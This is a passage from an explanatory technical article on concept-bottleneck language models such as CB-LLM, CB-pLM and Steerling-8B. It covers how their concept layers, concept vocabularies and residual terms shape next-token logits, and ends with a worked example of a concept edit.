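# Concept-bottleneck language models for interpretable and steerable text generation

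## What a concept-bottleneck language model is

A concept-bottleneck language model computes its predictions through a layer of units that each stand for a named concept, such as "sports" or "formal tone". Training pushes each unit's value to be high when its concept is present in the text and low when it is absent. The design is meant to let readers see which concepts produced a piece of text and let users change the text by changing a concept's value. Researchers have built such models for ordinary text and for proteins, which a language model can treat as strings of letters. The main examples are CB-LLM, from the University of California San Diego; CB-pLM, a protein model from the biotechnology company Genentech and its partners; and Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs.

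### From context to token

An ordinary language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce, typically has about 100,000 entries. A neural network, nearly always of the type known as a transformer, turns the text so far into a vector of numbers at each position. This vector is the hidden state, h, and it summarises the token at that position together with its context. A final linear map, the output layer, holds one row of weights W_y for every token y in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives the token's score, or logit:

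ℓ_y = h · W_y

To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum. Suppose the context is "The striker scored a late" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "goal", 3 for "penalty" and −2 for "banana". The probabilities are about 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%. The model draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a high probability. Nothing in this procedure gives a meaning to any single entry of h. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Steerling-8B, argues that ordinary models are opaque because training rewards only prediction, which gives no incentive to split the hidden state into parts that a person could name.

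CB-pLM and Steerling-8B learn by masked prediction rather than strictly left-to-right prediction. The training program replaces some tokens with blanks, and the model has to restore them from the tokens that remain. To train CB-pLM, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues blanked out a quarter of the tokens, most of which stand for single amino acids (*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, 2024). Steerling-8B uses a variant called masked diffusion, in which the share of blanks varies at random between none and all, so that the trained model can start from a stretch of blanks and fill it in over several passes. It completes text block by block but can fill the positions within a block in any order. As before, the last step passes the hidden state at the blank position through the output layer to produce logits.

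### The original concept bottleneck

The bottleneck comes from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the older idea of having a network first predict concepts that people have chosen, then predict the label from those concepts alone. A function g maps the input x to the concept values, c = g(x), and a function f maps these to the label, y = f(c). In one example, x is a knee x-ray, c holds ten clinical signs such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and y is a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. In another, the model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph of a bird and uses them to classify the bird into one of 200 species.

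Training such a model requires examples with both concept labels and final labels. It uses two losses, which are measures of error to be minimized. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, and the task loss compares the predicted label with the true one. Koh and colleagues tried three arrangements: training g and f separately, with f learning from the true concepts; training g first and then f on g's output; and training both together on the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. Accuracy was lower on the birds, where the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% and the separately trained one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

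In exchange, a person can correct the model by hand. A radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that value, and f then recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted values of two of the ten concepts with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

### Intervention, leakage and bypass

Overwriting the bone-spur value is an intervention, which means changing a concept's value and letting the rest of the model compute its output from the new value. An intervention changes only a number inside the model. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade. With a text generator, there is usually no true value to restore. A user sets "sports" high because she wants text about sports, so whether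 the intervention worked depends on the generated text.

Interventions work only as well as the units represent the concepts they are named after. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with very little weight on the concept loss, and inserting the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate.

One way a unit can fail to match its name is concept leakage, in which the unit carries information that the name doesn't cover. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Using images that included no 4s or 5s, they trained one unit to output the probability that a digit was a 4 and another to output the probability that it was a 5. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Since the correct answer to both questions was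 "no" for every image, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities still varied because some digits look more like a 4 or a 5 than others, and this variation helped the network distinguish odd from even. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example for language, in which a unit named "sports" also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic would still correctly predict the effect of changing that unit, but the label would describe only part of what had changed.

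Bypass is a different failure, in which information about the concept reaches the output by another route, so changing the unit has little effect. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel from the input directly to the label predictor would rule out clean intervention on a single concept, since it might carry that concept too. In the striker example, suppose that 0.5 of the logit for "goal" comes from the "sports" unit and the other 4.5 from elsewhere in the model. Setting the unit to zero leaves a logit of 4.5. If the other logits don't change, the probability of "goal" drops from 88% to 82%, and the text will most likely still be about football.

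*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats bypasses as one more source of leakage. For text generation, it helps to distinguish the two, because a leaky unit still affects the text, though imprecisely, while a unit with a bypass around it can detect its concept perfectly and have almost no effect on the text.

### Why text needs an unnamed channel

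Ten clinical signs can largely determine which of four grades a radiologist assigns, partly because radiologists use those same signs to grade, but a handful of concepts cannot determine which of 100,000 tokens comes next. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced CB-LLM, describes a version trained on news articles with four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. If the output layer received only a yes or no for each concept, it would have to give the same probabilities at every position of every sports article. The model could learn that "match" is more common in sport than in business news, but it could not put a verb after a subject or keep a player's name consistent from one sentence to the next.

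Longer lists of concepts do not remove the problem. CB-pLM has 718 named concepts for a vocabulary of only 33 tokens, but they describe the whole protein, such as its molecular weight or biological function, and don't determine which amino acid belongs at a given position. Steerling-8B has about 33,000 named concepts. According to the release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it also has about 100,000 concepts that it learned on its own, plus a residual for what the concepts don't capture.

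Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, met the difficulty first with images. Someone who wants to generate a face may have labels for hair colour, eye colour and skin tone, and these are nowhere near enough to draw one. Their remedy was an unnamed channel, a part of the concept layer with no preassigned meaning, which carries what the named concepts miss. For each named concept the layer computes two vectors, w⁺ for "present" and w⁻ for "absent", along with a probability ĉ that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

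w = ĉ w⁺ + (1 − ĉ) w⁻

and the unnamed vector travels beside these mixtures into the rest of the generator. To intervene, a user replaces ĉ with a value of her choice. An additional loss pushes the unnamed vector to point in a different direction from the named ones, as a guard against bypass.

Experiments by Ismail and Adebayo's team support the need for the unnamed channel. The team measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. On photographs of celebrities, their complete models scored between 8.2 and 9.3, about the same as ordinary generators, but the distance rose to 44.1 without the channel. Removing the channel also weakened control. The team took images that lacked a concept, switched the concept on, and had a separate classifier check the result. This succeeded in 25.6% of cases with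 the full design, 16.5% without the unnamed channel, and 9.2% with the better of two conventional methods for the same type of generator.

An unnamed channel is also unavoidably a side channel of the kind Koh and colleagues warned about. Sun and colleagues warn that, in text generation, the output layer may come to rely so heavily on the unnamed channel that the concept units no longer affect the choice of token.

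Adding unnamed units doesn't by itself stop leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy problem in which the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts and gave the model names for only two of them. A network given the true values of the two named facts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model, with just two units, scored 0.999 because information about the third fact had leaked into them. When the researchers added an unnamed unit, it did not reliably capture the missing fact, and the named units still carried information beyond their own facts.

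Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. Most treat it as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, because a strict bottleneck discards information the task needs, and that the better test is whether the model still responds correctly when someone intervenes. For language, the list is always incomplete, so the model has to carry the missing information somewhere. The argument for putting it in an unnamed channel is that this keeps it separate from the units people read and adjust, and lets them measure how much of a prediction depends on it.

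### Built in or recovered afterwards

Most work on understanding language models starts from a finished model. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept off the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the hidden state into many features, few of them active at once, which researchers then try to name. Post-hoc steering estimates a direction for a concept from the trained model's activations and adds it to the hidden state during generation. Madsen and colleagues object that a probe can find information the model never uses, that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points yield different features, and that a post-hoc steering direction is only an estimate. In a concept layer, the concept's unit lies on the path to the output by construction, and its direction is one of the model's own parameters. Madsen and colleagues are defending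 their own product, but their point about probes has older support. In the x-ray study, probes on an ordinary network recovered the clinical signs with an error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck. However, a concept layer needs concept labels during training and a list of concepts fixed in advance, whereas a probe works on any open model and for concepts chosen after the model was trained. Even though a concept unit lies on the path to the output, its name may be inaccurate, and the prediction may depend little on it.

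### From images to Steerling-8B

The first language systems with concept layers classified text. Sun and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this kind, neither of which could generate text. Concept layers were then extended to generation in Ismail and Adebayo's image models, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies the method to molecules, credits them as the first to do this. Ismail and Adebayo had tested the method only on images, and noted that it was unclear what kind of thing the concepts should be for text.

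CB-pLM followed in November 2024, in sizes from 24 million to 3 billion parameters, with Ismail and Adebayo again among the authors. CB-LLM came out a month later and appeared at ICLR 2025. It adds a concept layer to an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) did something similar for image generators, to avoid the expense of training them from scratch.

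Guide Labs instead trained Steerling-8B with the concept layer in place from the start, using 1.35 trillion tokens. It released the model on 23 February 2026 and published the technical report later that year. Steerling-8B differs from earlier models in combining general-purpose text, 8 billion parameters and concepts throughout pretraining. The release post calls it the first inherently interpretable language model, though the teams behind CB-pLM and CB-LLM had each claimed a similar first in 2024. The model follows directly from the image work, since Ismail and Adebayo founded Guide Labs. Adebayo already listed the company as his affiliation on the 2024 image paper, when Ismail was still at Genentech.

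## Where the named concepts and their labels come from

A concept unit gets its meaning from labelled examples, so errors in the labels tend to become errors in the unit. Of the three main models, CB-LLM reuses the classes of existing datasets, while CB-pLM takes its labels from a protein database and a few formulas. For the third, Steerling-8B, other language models proposed most of the concepts and labelled the text.

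### Dataset classes in CB-LLM

For text generation, Sun and colleagues took both the concepts and the labels from four standard text-classification datasets. SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and Yelp Polarity (customer reviews) each have two classes, positive and negative. AG News has four news topics, and DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, has 14 subject classes. A chatbot from the same project has four concept units. Two detect whether the user's question is benign or harmful, and two control whether the answer is benign or toxic.

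Labels of this kind take no extra work, and they make it easy to check whether a unit detects its concept in new text. But they are very coarse, so a single "sport" unit cannot distinguish tennis from football.

Sun and colleagues used much longer lists for a version of CB-LLM that only classifies text. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and ended up with 208 concepts for SST2, the shortest list, and 476 for DBpedia, the longest. The Yelp list includes "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". Asking a language model whether each DBpedia concept applied to each of 560,000 texts would have taken about 267 million queries. They instead used a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A concept's score for a text is the dot product of their two vectors. Scoring the largest datasets this way took about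 1.6 hours.

Sun and colleagues then set to zero every negative score and every score for a concept from the wrong class's list. This raised classification accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the correct class. Suppose a customer praises the lobster but gives a negative review because of the price. If "amazing flavors" is on the positive list, its label for this review becomes zero, even though the review praises the food. Sun and colleagues note that the same scoring could supply concepts for the text generator, but their generation experiments use only the dataset classes.

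### Protein annotations in CB-pLM

Ismail and colleagues had a much richer starting point because biologists have been annotating proteins for decades. Of CB-pLM's 718 concepts, 704 come from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. These are 162 cellular components, 159 protein clusters, 140 biological processes, 106 molecular functions, 101 taxa and 36 organisms. The team left out rare annotations. Most proteins lack values for most concepts, and training ignores the missing values rather than treating them as negative labels.

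The other 14 concepts are quantities that a program calculates from the sequence itself, such as molecular weight and electric charge. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of a protein's amino acids that are F, W or Y. A protein with 18 of these among 200 amino acids has an aromaticity of 0.09. This value is free of annotator error, and anyone can recalculate it for a newly generated protein, but such a protein has no database entry to confirm its biological function.

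Since all these values describe whole proteins, none of them tells the model which amino acids are responsible.

### How Atlas builds a vocabulary for text

Most properties of ordinary text can't be calculated with a formula, as aromaticity can. Before training Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs team looked for an existing list of concepts that would suit a general language model and found none, according to the model's technical report. A dictionary of 40,000 frequent words misses ideas that take more than one word to express, the features of a sparse autoencoder may not mean anything to a person, and classes like those in AG News cover too little. The team therefore built its own system for turning documents into concepts, which Monson, Azim and Adebayo describe in *Atlas* (2025).

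The first step produces tags, which are short descriptions in free wording. The developers cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short chunks. They gave each chunk to Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, with a set of fields to fill in. For web text, the fields cover the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For a chunk about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon, the tags included "video-games", "how-to", "technical" and "random-generation". This step produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The developers deliberately collected more than they needed because later steps can merge duplicates but cannot recover an idea that was never tagged.

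The second step groups the tags. An embedding model turns each distinct tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together. The developers tried between 100 and 100,000 groups and chose 80,000 because finer divisions hardly made the groups more coherent. In some groups, the tags share little more than spelling. An illustration in the technical report shows one such group, with "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar". To find these groups, the developers had Mistral rate tags from the centre of each group, from its edge and from random places in between. This filter removed 17,443 groups and left 62,557.

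Mistral wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, based on 50 to 100 of the group's tags. Many groups still had the same meaning as others, so the developers linked those with very similar names and descriptions and had a language model write one new name for each linked set. After two or three rounds, about 33,606 concepts remained.

These make up the content domain, which ranges from "Orbital mechanics" to "Careers in sales and support". The developers added three shorter lists of their own:

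- about 80 tone labels, for qualities such as formality or sarcasm;
- 38 demographic labels, such as "Female";
- 8 alignment labels, for text that bears on whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as a passage encouraging deception might.

Together, the four domains contain 33,732 labels.

In the third step, the developers trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to label text directly. Its training examples came from Mistral's tags. If Mistral tagged a chunk "icy-satellites", and that tag had been grouped into the concept "Planetary moons", the chunk counted as an example of "Planetary moons". The developers used 2.3 million chunks, selected so that rare concepts would also have examples. For content concepts, the annotator turns a chunk into a vector, compares it with each concept's vector, and assigns the concepts that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number. It uses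 simpler classifiers for the other three domains. Guide Labs then ran the annotator on the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion chunks.

The labels lose some accuracy at each step. A language model rated their relevance to their chunks on a scale from 1 (not present) to 5 (central). The average was 3.62 for Mistral's tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them, and 2.94 for the annotator's predictions on chunks it had not trained on. The last figure matters most because Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's predictions. Monson and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 97% for the annotator, but they measured it on chunks from its training data and counted any score of 2 ("weakly present") or higher as a success.

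The judge was Mistral Small, the same model that had written the tags and names, so it could have missed its own errors. However, it does not seem to have scored them too high, since people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

### What a chunk label leaves open

Atlas labels chunks because a long document usually covers several ideas, and a language model asked to tag all of it tends to produce a broad summary. On the Pokémon page, for example, one chunk explains the probability of finding a rare creature, while another retells an episode in which the characters go fishing. The program builds each chunk by adding consecutive sentences until the chunk reaches 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, where a single idea often needs more text.

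Labelling every token separately would be more precise, but many concepts belong to a phrase or a sentence rather than to a single token. One example in the technical report is "So after a long day of shopping she stopped by an ice cream shop", with the labels "Female", "Shopping" and "Dessert". A reader can match "Female" to "she" and "Dessert" to "ice cream", but the labels indicate only that all three concepts occur somewhere in the chunk, and the training loss requires no more than that. If the "Dessert" unit is already high at "stopped", the labels don't show whether this is an error or a useful anticipation of the ice cream.

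A concept can be present in a chunk of text without being labelled. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes unlabelled concepts as unknown. A chunk about eating ice cream in Rome might lack a tourism label because the text has nothing to do with tourism, because the annotator missed the connection, or because the chunk already had the maximum number of labels.

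### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, and another language model may well approve of it. The Guide Labs team therefore tested the names on people, in two phases. Both relied on lifted words, which are words that occur unusually often in the chunks labelled with a concept. The lift of a word w for a concept c is

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

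where P(w | c) is the word's frequency in chunks with that label and P(w) its frequency in all chunks. If "oven" makes up one word in 500 in the "Dessert" chunks and one in 10,000 overall, its lift is 20. Very rare words can reach a high lift by chance, so the researchers excluded them.

In the first phase, nine annotators worked on 100 concepts from across the subject areas. They saw only the lifted words, not the Atlas name. For each list, they proposed a name and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% rated the list as a recognisable concept (4 or 5), 27% as borderline, and 17% as incoherent or noisy. Annotators were unanimous on whether the words were coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

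In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well names fitted the lifted words of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names scored 3.98 on average, and the names people wrote in the first phase scored 3.50. The researchers also included wrong names as distractors. The most convincing type, the name of a different concept with a similar meaning, scored 2.72.

This is good evidence that Atlas names usually describe the vocabulary of the text they label. Their lead over human names was 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists and more than 0.5 for the others, which is hard to explain if Mistral wrote plausible names for anything. Mistral's prompt contained dozens of tags from the group, whereas the human namers had only the lifted words, so the result doesn't show that Mistral is better at naming things than people are. The 34 concepts are also only about 0.1%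 of the library, and the researchers accept that the study supports the naming method but doesn't validate each concept.

The study does not test Steerling-8B's units. The lifted words come from text that Atlas labelled, and the language model was not used to produce them. The results would have been the same even if the unit named "Dessert" responded to every mention of food.

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing the units themselves, though only for their classifier. They asked crowd workers to rate whether a unit's name matched the texts on which that unit was most active. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach that used a language model to label the concepts. The test gives little evidence about texts on which a unit is only moderately active.

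### Overlapping concepts and missing ones

The four AG News classes are mutually exclusive. An article about the sale of a football club must be labelled either sport or business, and a "sport" label also trains the model to treat the article as not business. This is often inaccurate, but exclusive classes give every text one correct label and each unit a clearly separate role.

Atlas concepts overlap. Monson and colleagues show a passage about the goddess Inanna and her two suitors, whose tags lead to the concepts "Mythological narratives", "Ancient Mesopotamian studies", "Divine being classifications", "Divine Feminine Figures" and "Interpersonal disputes". When the model predicts the word "goddess" in such a passage, any of the first four could reasonably contribute, and the labels do not determine how much each one does. If one unit contributes little, closely related units may contribute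 the rest, so switching it off may hardly change the topic.

A related dataset shows how common such overlap can be. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) covers 95 million chunks of mostly educational web text, which Guide Labs labelled using an improved version of the pipeline and a different vocabulary of 16,790 concepts. The average chunk has 14.73 labels. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 83.6% of chunks and "Informational" to 79.8%, and 75.5% have both. Only about 4% of chunks are labelled "Informational" but not "Matter-of-fact", so a model trained on these labels would see few examples that separate the two. Because "Matter-of-fact" applies to most chunks, it also does little to distinguish one from another.

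Some protein concepts overlap by definition. CB-pLM's helix fraction is the share of amino acids of six types, including all three that count towards aromaticity. A protein's aromaticity therefore cannot exceed its helix fraction, and a user who asks for high aromaticity and a low helix fraction may be asking for a protein that cannot exist.

Any fixed vocabulary also leaves things out. About 38% of the Atlas concepts belong to science, including more than 3,700 in mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra. Tone, demographics and alignment together have 126 labels. The Guide Labs team attributes the distribution across subjects to the training corpus, not to editorial choice. But the developers drew the original 6.6 million documents in roughly equal numbers from each category, so mathematics had about as much influence on the vocabulary as the web did. The coherence filter may also have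 removed some real concepts along with the noise. An idea that became common only after the developers collected the documents has no unit of its own.

The FineWeb version shows how much the result depends on such decisions. It drops the demographic and alignment domains and adds one for named entities, such as Stockholm, and one for document type. Steerling-8B can still represent what its list omits through the concepts it learns in its unnamed channel, but someone has to work out afterwards what those concepts stand for.

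## How the concept layer feeds the next-token prediction

CB-LLM, CB-pLM and Steerling-8B all put the concept layer just before the linear output layer. The transformer computes the hidden state h, the concept layer converts h into concept values and an unnamed part, and the output layer converts both into logits. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each concept contributes a definite amount to each token's logit. If there were nonlinear layers between the concepts and the logits, the effect of one concept could depend on the values of all the others.

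The three models differ in how often they compute the concept values, how they join the named and unnamed parts, and how much of h still reaches the output layer. The last difference determines whether the concept layer is a bottleneck as Koh and colleagues define it.

### CB-LLM: two layers side by side

Sun and colleagues attach two small layers to Llama 3's transformer, and both read the same hidden state. The first computes one number for each named concept and replaces negative results with zero:

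c = ReLU(f(h))

ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive values unchanged, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 stays 3. Sun and colleagues discard negative values because their meaning is unclear. A value of −2 for "positive review" might mean that the text contains no praise, as in a list of opening hours, or that it contains criticism. ReLU sets no upper limit on concept values.

The second layer, which Sun and colleagues call the unsupervised layer, computes a list of numbers z with no assigned meaning. CB-LLM lays the two lists end to end and passes them to a new output layer, which has one weight for every pairing of a list entry with a token. Leaving aside any constant term, the logit of token y is

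ℓ_y = Σ_i c_i A_iy + Σ_j z_j B_jy

where A_iy is the weight from concept i to token y, and B_jy is the weight from unnamed unit j to the same token. Suppose the "sport" unit of the news model has the value 3 and its weight for "goal" is 0.5. The unit then adds 1.5 to the logit of "goal".

CB-LLM computes the concept values at every position, so they can change within a phrase. Sun and colleagues show a review in which the sentiment units are neutral at "zero" and strongly positive after "zero complaints". The weights in A stay the same for every text. With four news concepts and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, A has about half a million entries, and a reader can sort them to see which tokens have the largest weights for "sport". A penalty during training pushes many of these weights towards zero, so each concept affects a limited set of tokens.

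The formula does not limit what z contains. If the unsupervised layer has at least as many entries as h, it can pass on a complete copy of the hidden state. The output layer could then reproduce any prediction of an ordinary Llama model, even if every weight in A were zero. Sun and colleagues therefore rely on training to make the model use its concept units.

### CB-pLM: one set of values for a whole protein

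CB-pLM computes its concept values once per protein, because its labels describe whole proteins. Every sequence begins with a special marker, and the transformer's hidden state at that marker, h₀, summarizes the sequence. A small network g converts this summary into 718 concept values, ĉ = g(h₀). Ismail and colleagues scale numerical properties such as molecular weight to lie between 0 and 1, so all concepts share the same range.

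Each concept also has a vector e_i, which the model learns, and the concept layer multiplies it by the concept's value:

z_i = ĉ_i e_i

This is simpler than the concept layer in the earlier image models, which mixed one vector for "present" with another for "absent". Here a concept with the value 0 contributes nothing. A second network converts the hidden state at each blank position into an unnamed vector h̃, which training is meant to clear of concept information. The model lays the 718 concept vectors and h̃ end to end, and a single linear layer computes the logits. For amino acid y at a blank position M, this gives

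ℓ_y = Σ_i ĉ_i a_iy + h̃_M · D_y

where D_y holds the output weights for the unnamed vector, and a_iy is the dot product of e_i with the output weights that connect concept i to amino acid y. The numbers a_iy depend neither on the protein nor on the position. There are 718 × 33, or 23,694, of them, which is few enough to print in full.

The named concepts therefore add the same amounts to the logits at every blank in a protein. Only the unnamed vector differs from one blank to the next. Suppose a user raises the aromaticity value, which adds 1 to the logit of the aromatic amino acid F and nothing to that of L. For simplicity, assume F and L are the only candidates. At a blank where F had a probability of 5%, it now has 13%, and where it had 50%, it now has 73%. F becomes more likely at every blank, but the unnamed vector still determines where it is most likely.

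This arrangement suits aromaticity, which depends only on how many amino acids of each kind a protein contains. A biological function also depends on their order. Raising the value of a function concept can make certain amino acids more common among the blanks, but it can't directly control which amino acid goes in which blank.

Ismail and colleagues contrast CB-pLM with conditional protein models, which receive the desired properties as tags in the input, next to the sequence. Many transformer layers lie between a tag and the prediction, and the model may learn to ignore the tag. In CB-pLM, the concept values enter at the last step, so a user can check how large their weights are before generating anything. If all of a concept's weights are close to zero, changing its value will have little effect.

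### Steerling-8B: the hidden state as a sum

CB-LLM and CB-pLM give each concept its own place in a longer vector. Steerling-8B instead represents concepts as directions in the same space as the hidden state and adds them together.

The hidden state has 4,096 entries and comes from a transformer with 32 layers. The transformer works on blocks of 64 tokens, and each position has access to its whole block and to all earlier blocks. At every position, two small networks, f and g, read h and compute the concept values:

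k = σ(f(h)) for the 33,732 named concepts

u = σ(g(h)) for the 101,196 unknown concepts

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.95. It does this for each concept separately, so several can be close to 1 at the same time, as sport and finance should be in a passage about a football club's finances.

Every named concept i has a vector K_i with 4,096 entries, and every unknown concept j has a vector U_j of the same length. The model learns both sets during training. The concept layer weights each vector by the concept's value and adds up the results:

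k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i

û = Σ_j u_j U_j

It then computes the residual, which is whatever these two sums have missed, and adds all three parts together:

ε = h − k̂ − û

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The output layer receives h̄. Guide Labs gives the same sum on the page for its released software and calls ε a small correction term. But the formula doesn't keep ε small, and two features of the design leave a good deal for ε to represent.

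Guide Labs' finished model keeps only the 32 highest named concepts and the 128 highest unknown ones at each position. Without this limit, every concept would contribute a little to every token, because the sigmoid never returns exactly zero. For example, 33,732 concepts with a value of 0.001 each would add up to about as much as 34 fully active ones. With the limit, a person has at most 160 concept contributions to read for any logit, and whatever the other concepts would have added to the sum goes into the residual.

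The other is the way the model stores the unknown concepts. A full table of their vectors would need 101,196 × 4,096 numbers, or about 414 million. The Guide Labs team replaced it with the product of two smaller tables, U = AB. Table A has 256 numbers for each unknown concept, and table B has 256 rows of 4,096 numbers. Together they hold about 27 million numbers, roughly a fifteenth of the full table. But every U_j is now a weighted sum of the same 256 rows of B, so û can vary in at most 256 independent directions out of 4,096. When the team compared the two versions in a smaller trial model, the concepts supplied about 90% of the total size of the logit contributions with the full table and 80% with the smaller tables, and the residual supplied the rest.

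### The logit as a sum of contributions

In an ordinary model, the logit of token y is h · W_y. Putting the three parts of h̄ in place of h gives

ℓ_y = (k̂ + û + ε) · W_y

A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so this becomes

ℓ_y = Σ_i k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ_j u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

The number K_i · W_y is the effect of one unit of concept i on token y. When it is negative, the concept makes the token less likely. Like A_iy in CB-LLM and a_iy in CB-pLM, it is the same for every text, and only the concept's value k_i changes with the context.

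The formulas for all three models therefore have the same form, in which each concept's value is multiplied by a fixed effect and an unnamed part is added. The models differ in how freely they can set the effects. CB-LLM learns a separate weight for every pair of concept and token. Steerling-8B has 100,281 tokens, so separate weights for its named concepts would number about 3.4 billion, almost half the size of the model. It instead stores 4,096 numbers per concept, about 138 million in total, and computes a concept's effect on each token as the dot product of those numbers with the token's row in W. A concept must therefore affect tokens with similar rows in similar ways. If the rows for "goal" and "goals" are nearly the same, no concept can raise the score of one of these words much without raising the other's.

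### Why the residual restores the hidden state

The definition of ε has a further consequence. Inserting it into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Everything cancels except h, so the output layer receives exactly the vector that the transformer produced and computes the same probabilities as it would without the concept layer.

The cancellation does not depend on whether the concept values are correct. For example, if a hidden state has two entries, h = (3, 1), and k̂ = (1, 0) and û = (0.5, 0.5), then the residual is (1.5, 0.5) and the three add up to (3, 1). If the network f is wrong and outputs k̂ = (−10, 7) instead, the residual becomes (12.5, −6.5) and the sum is still (3, 1). Replacing f in the finished model with a random number generator would leave every token's probability unchanged, as long as no one edited a concept. The concept contributions would be meaningless,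 but they would still add up exactly to each logit.

The layer therefore decomposes the hidden state without restricting it. In Koh and colleagues' model, two x-rays with the same ten concept values had to receive the same grade, because those values were the second network's only input. In Steerling-8B, two contexts with the same 134,928 concept values could still lead to different tokens, because their residuals may differ. By this standard, Steerling-8B has a concept layer but no bottleneck. CB-LLM and CB-pLM are not strict bottlenecks either, since both pass on an unnamed vector. They compute that vector with a learned function of the hidden state, which may not preserve everything in it, whereas Steerling-8B computes its residual by subtraction, so nothing in the hidden state is lost.

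In December 2025, Guide Labs described an earlier, stricter version of the concept layer that passed on only k̂ + û, and explained that this cut the direct path from the hidden state to the logits. Anything in h that the concepts failed to express was lost, and contexts with the same concept values had to produce the same logits. Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, includes the residual because trial models without it were clearly worse at predicting text. In its technical report, the team writes that the architecture "forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation", which suggests that the concept layer restricts what information reaches the logits. But the team also notes in an appendix that h̄ is identical to h, which rules out such a restriction.

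The model is pushed to use its concepts only during training, when part of the residual is randomly removed and the cancellation is therefore sometimes incomplete. The removal rate is 10% during the main run and 30% during a shorter second stage. The output layer then has to predict the token from an incomplete vector, and it does better if the concepts already contain the missing information. Training can therefore shift information from the residual into the concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use them for any particular token, because the residual is complete again whenever someone uses the model.

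### What an edit does to the probabilities

A layer that changes nothing by default can still be a place to make changes. Suppose a user raises or lowers the value of concept i by an amount Δ after the model has computed the residual. The output layer then receives h + Δ K_i, and the logit of each token y changes by

Δ (K_i · W_y)

Both factors are available in advance, so the user can calculate the shift for every token without running the model.

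An edit works only if the residual ε keeps the value it had before the edit. If the program recomputed ε after the edit, the new residual would be smaller by exactly Δ K_i, the sum would return to h, and the edit would have no effect. CB-LLM and CB-pLM don't have this complication because their unnamed vectors don't depend on the concept values.

An example with three tokens and two named concepts shows the arithmetic. One unit of "sports" contributes 1.5 to the logit of "goal", −0.5 to the logit of "market" and 0 to the logit of "the". One unit of "finance" contributes −0.5 to "goal", 2.0 to "market" and 0 to "the". At the current position, "sports" has the value 0.8 and "finance" has the value 0.1.

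| Contribution to the logit | goal | market | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (0.8) | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Finance (0.1) | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Logit | 1.55 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Probability | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

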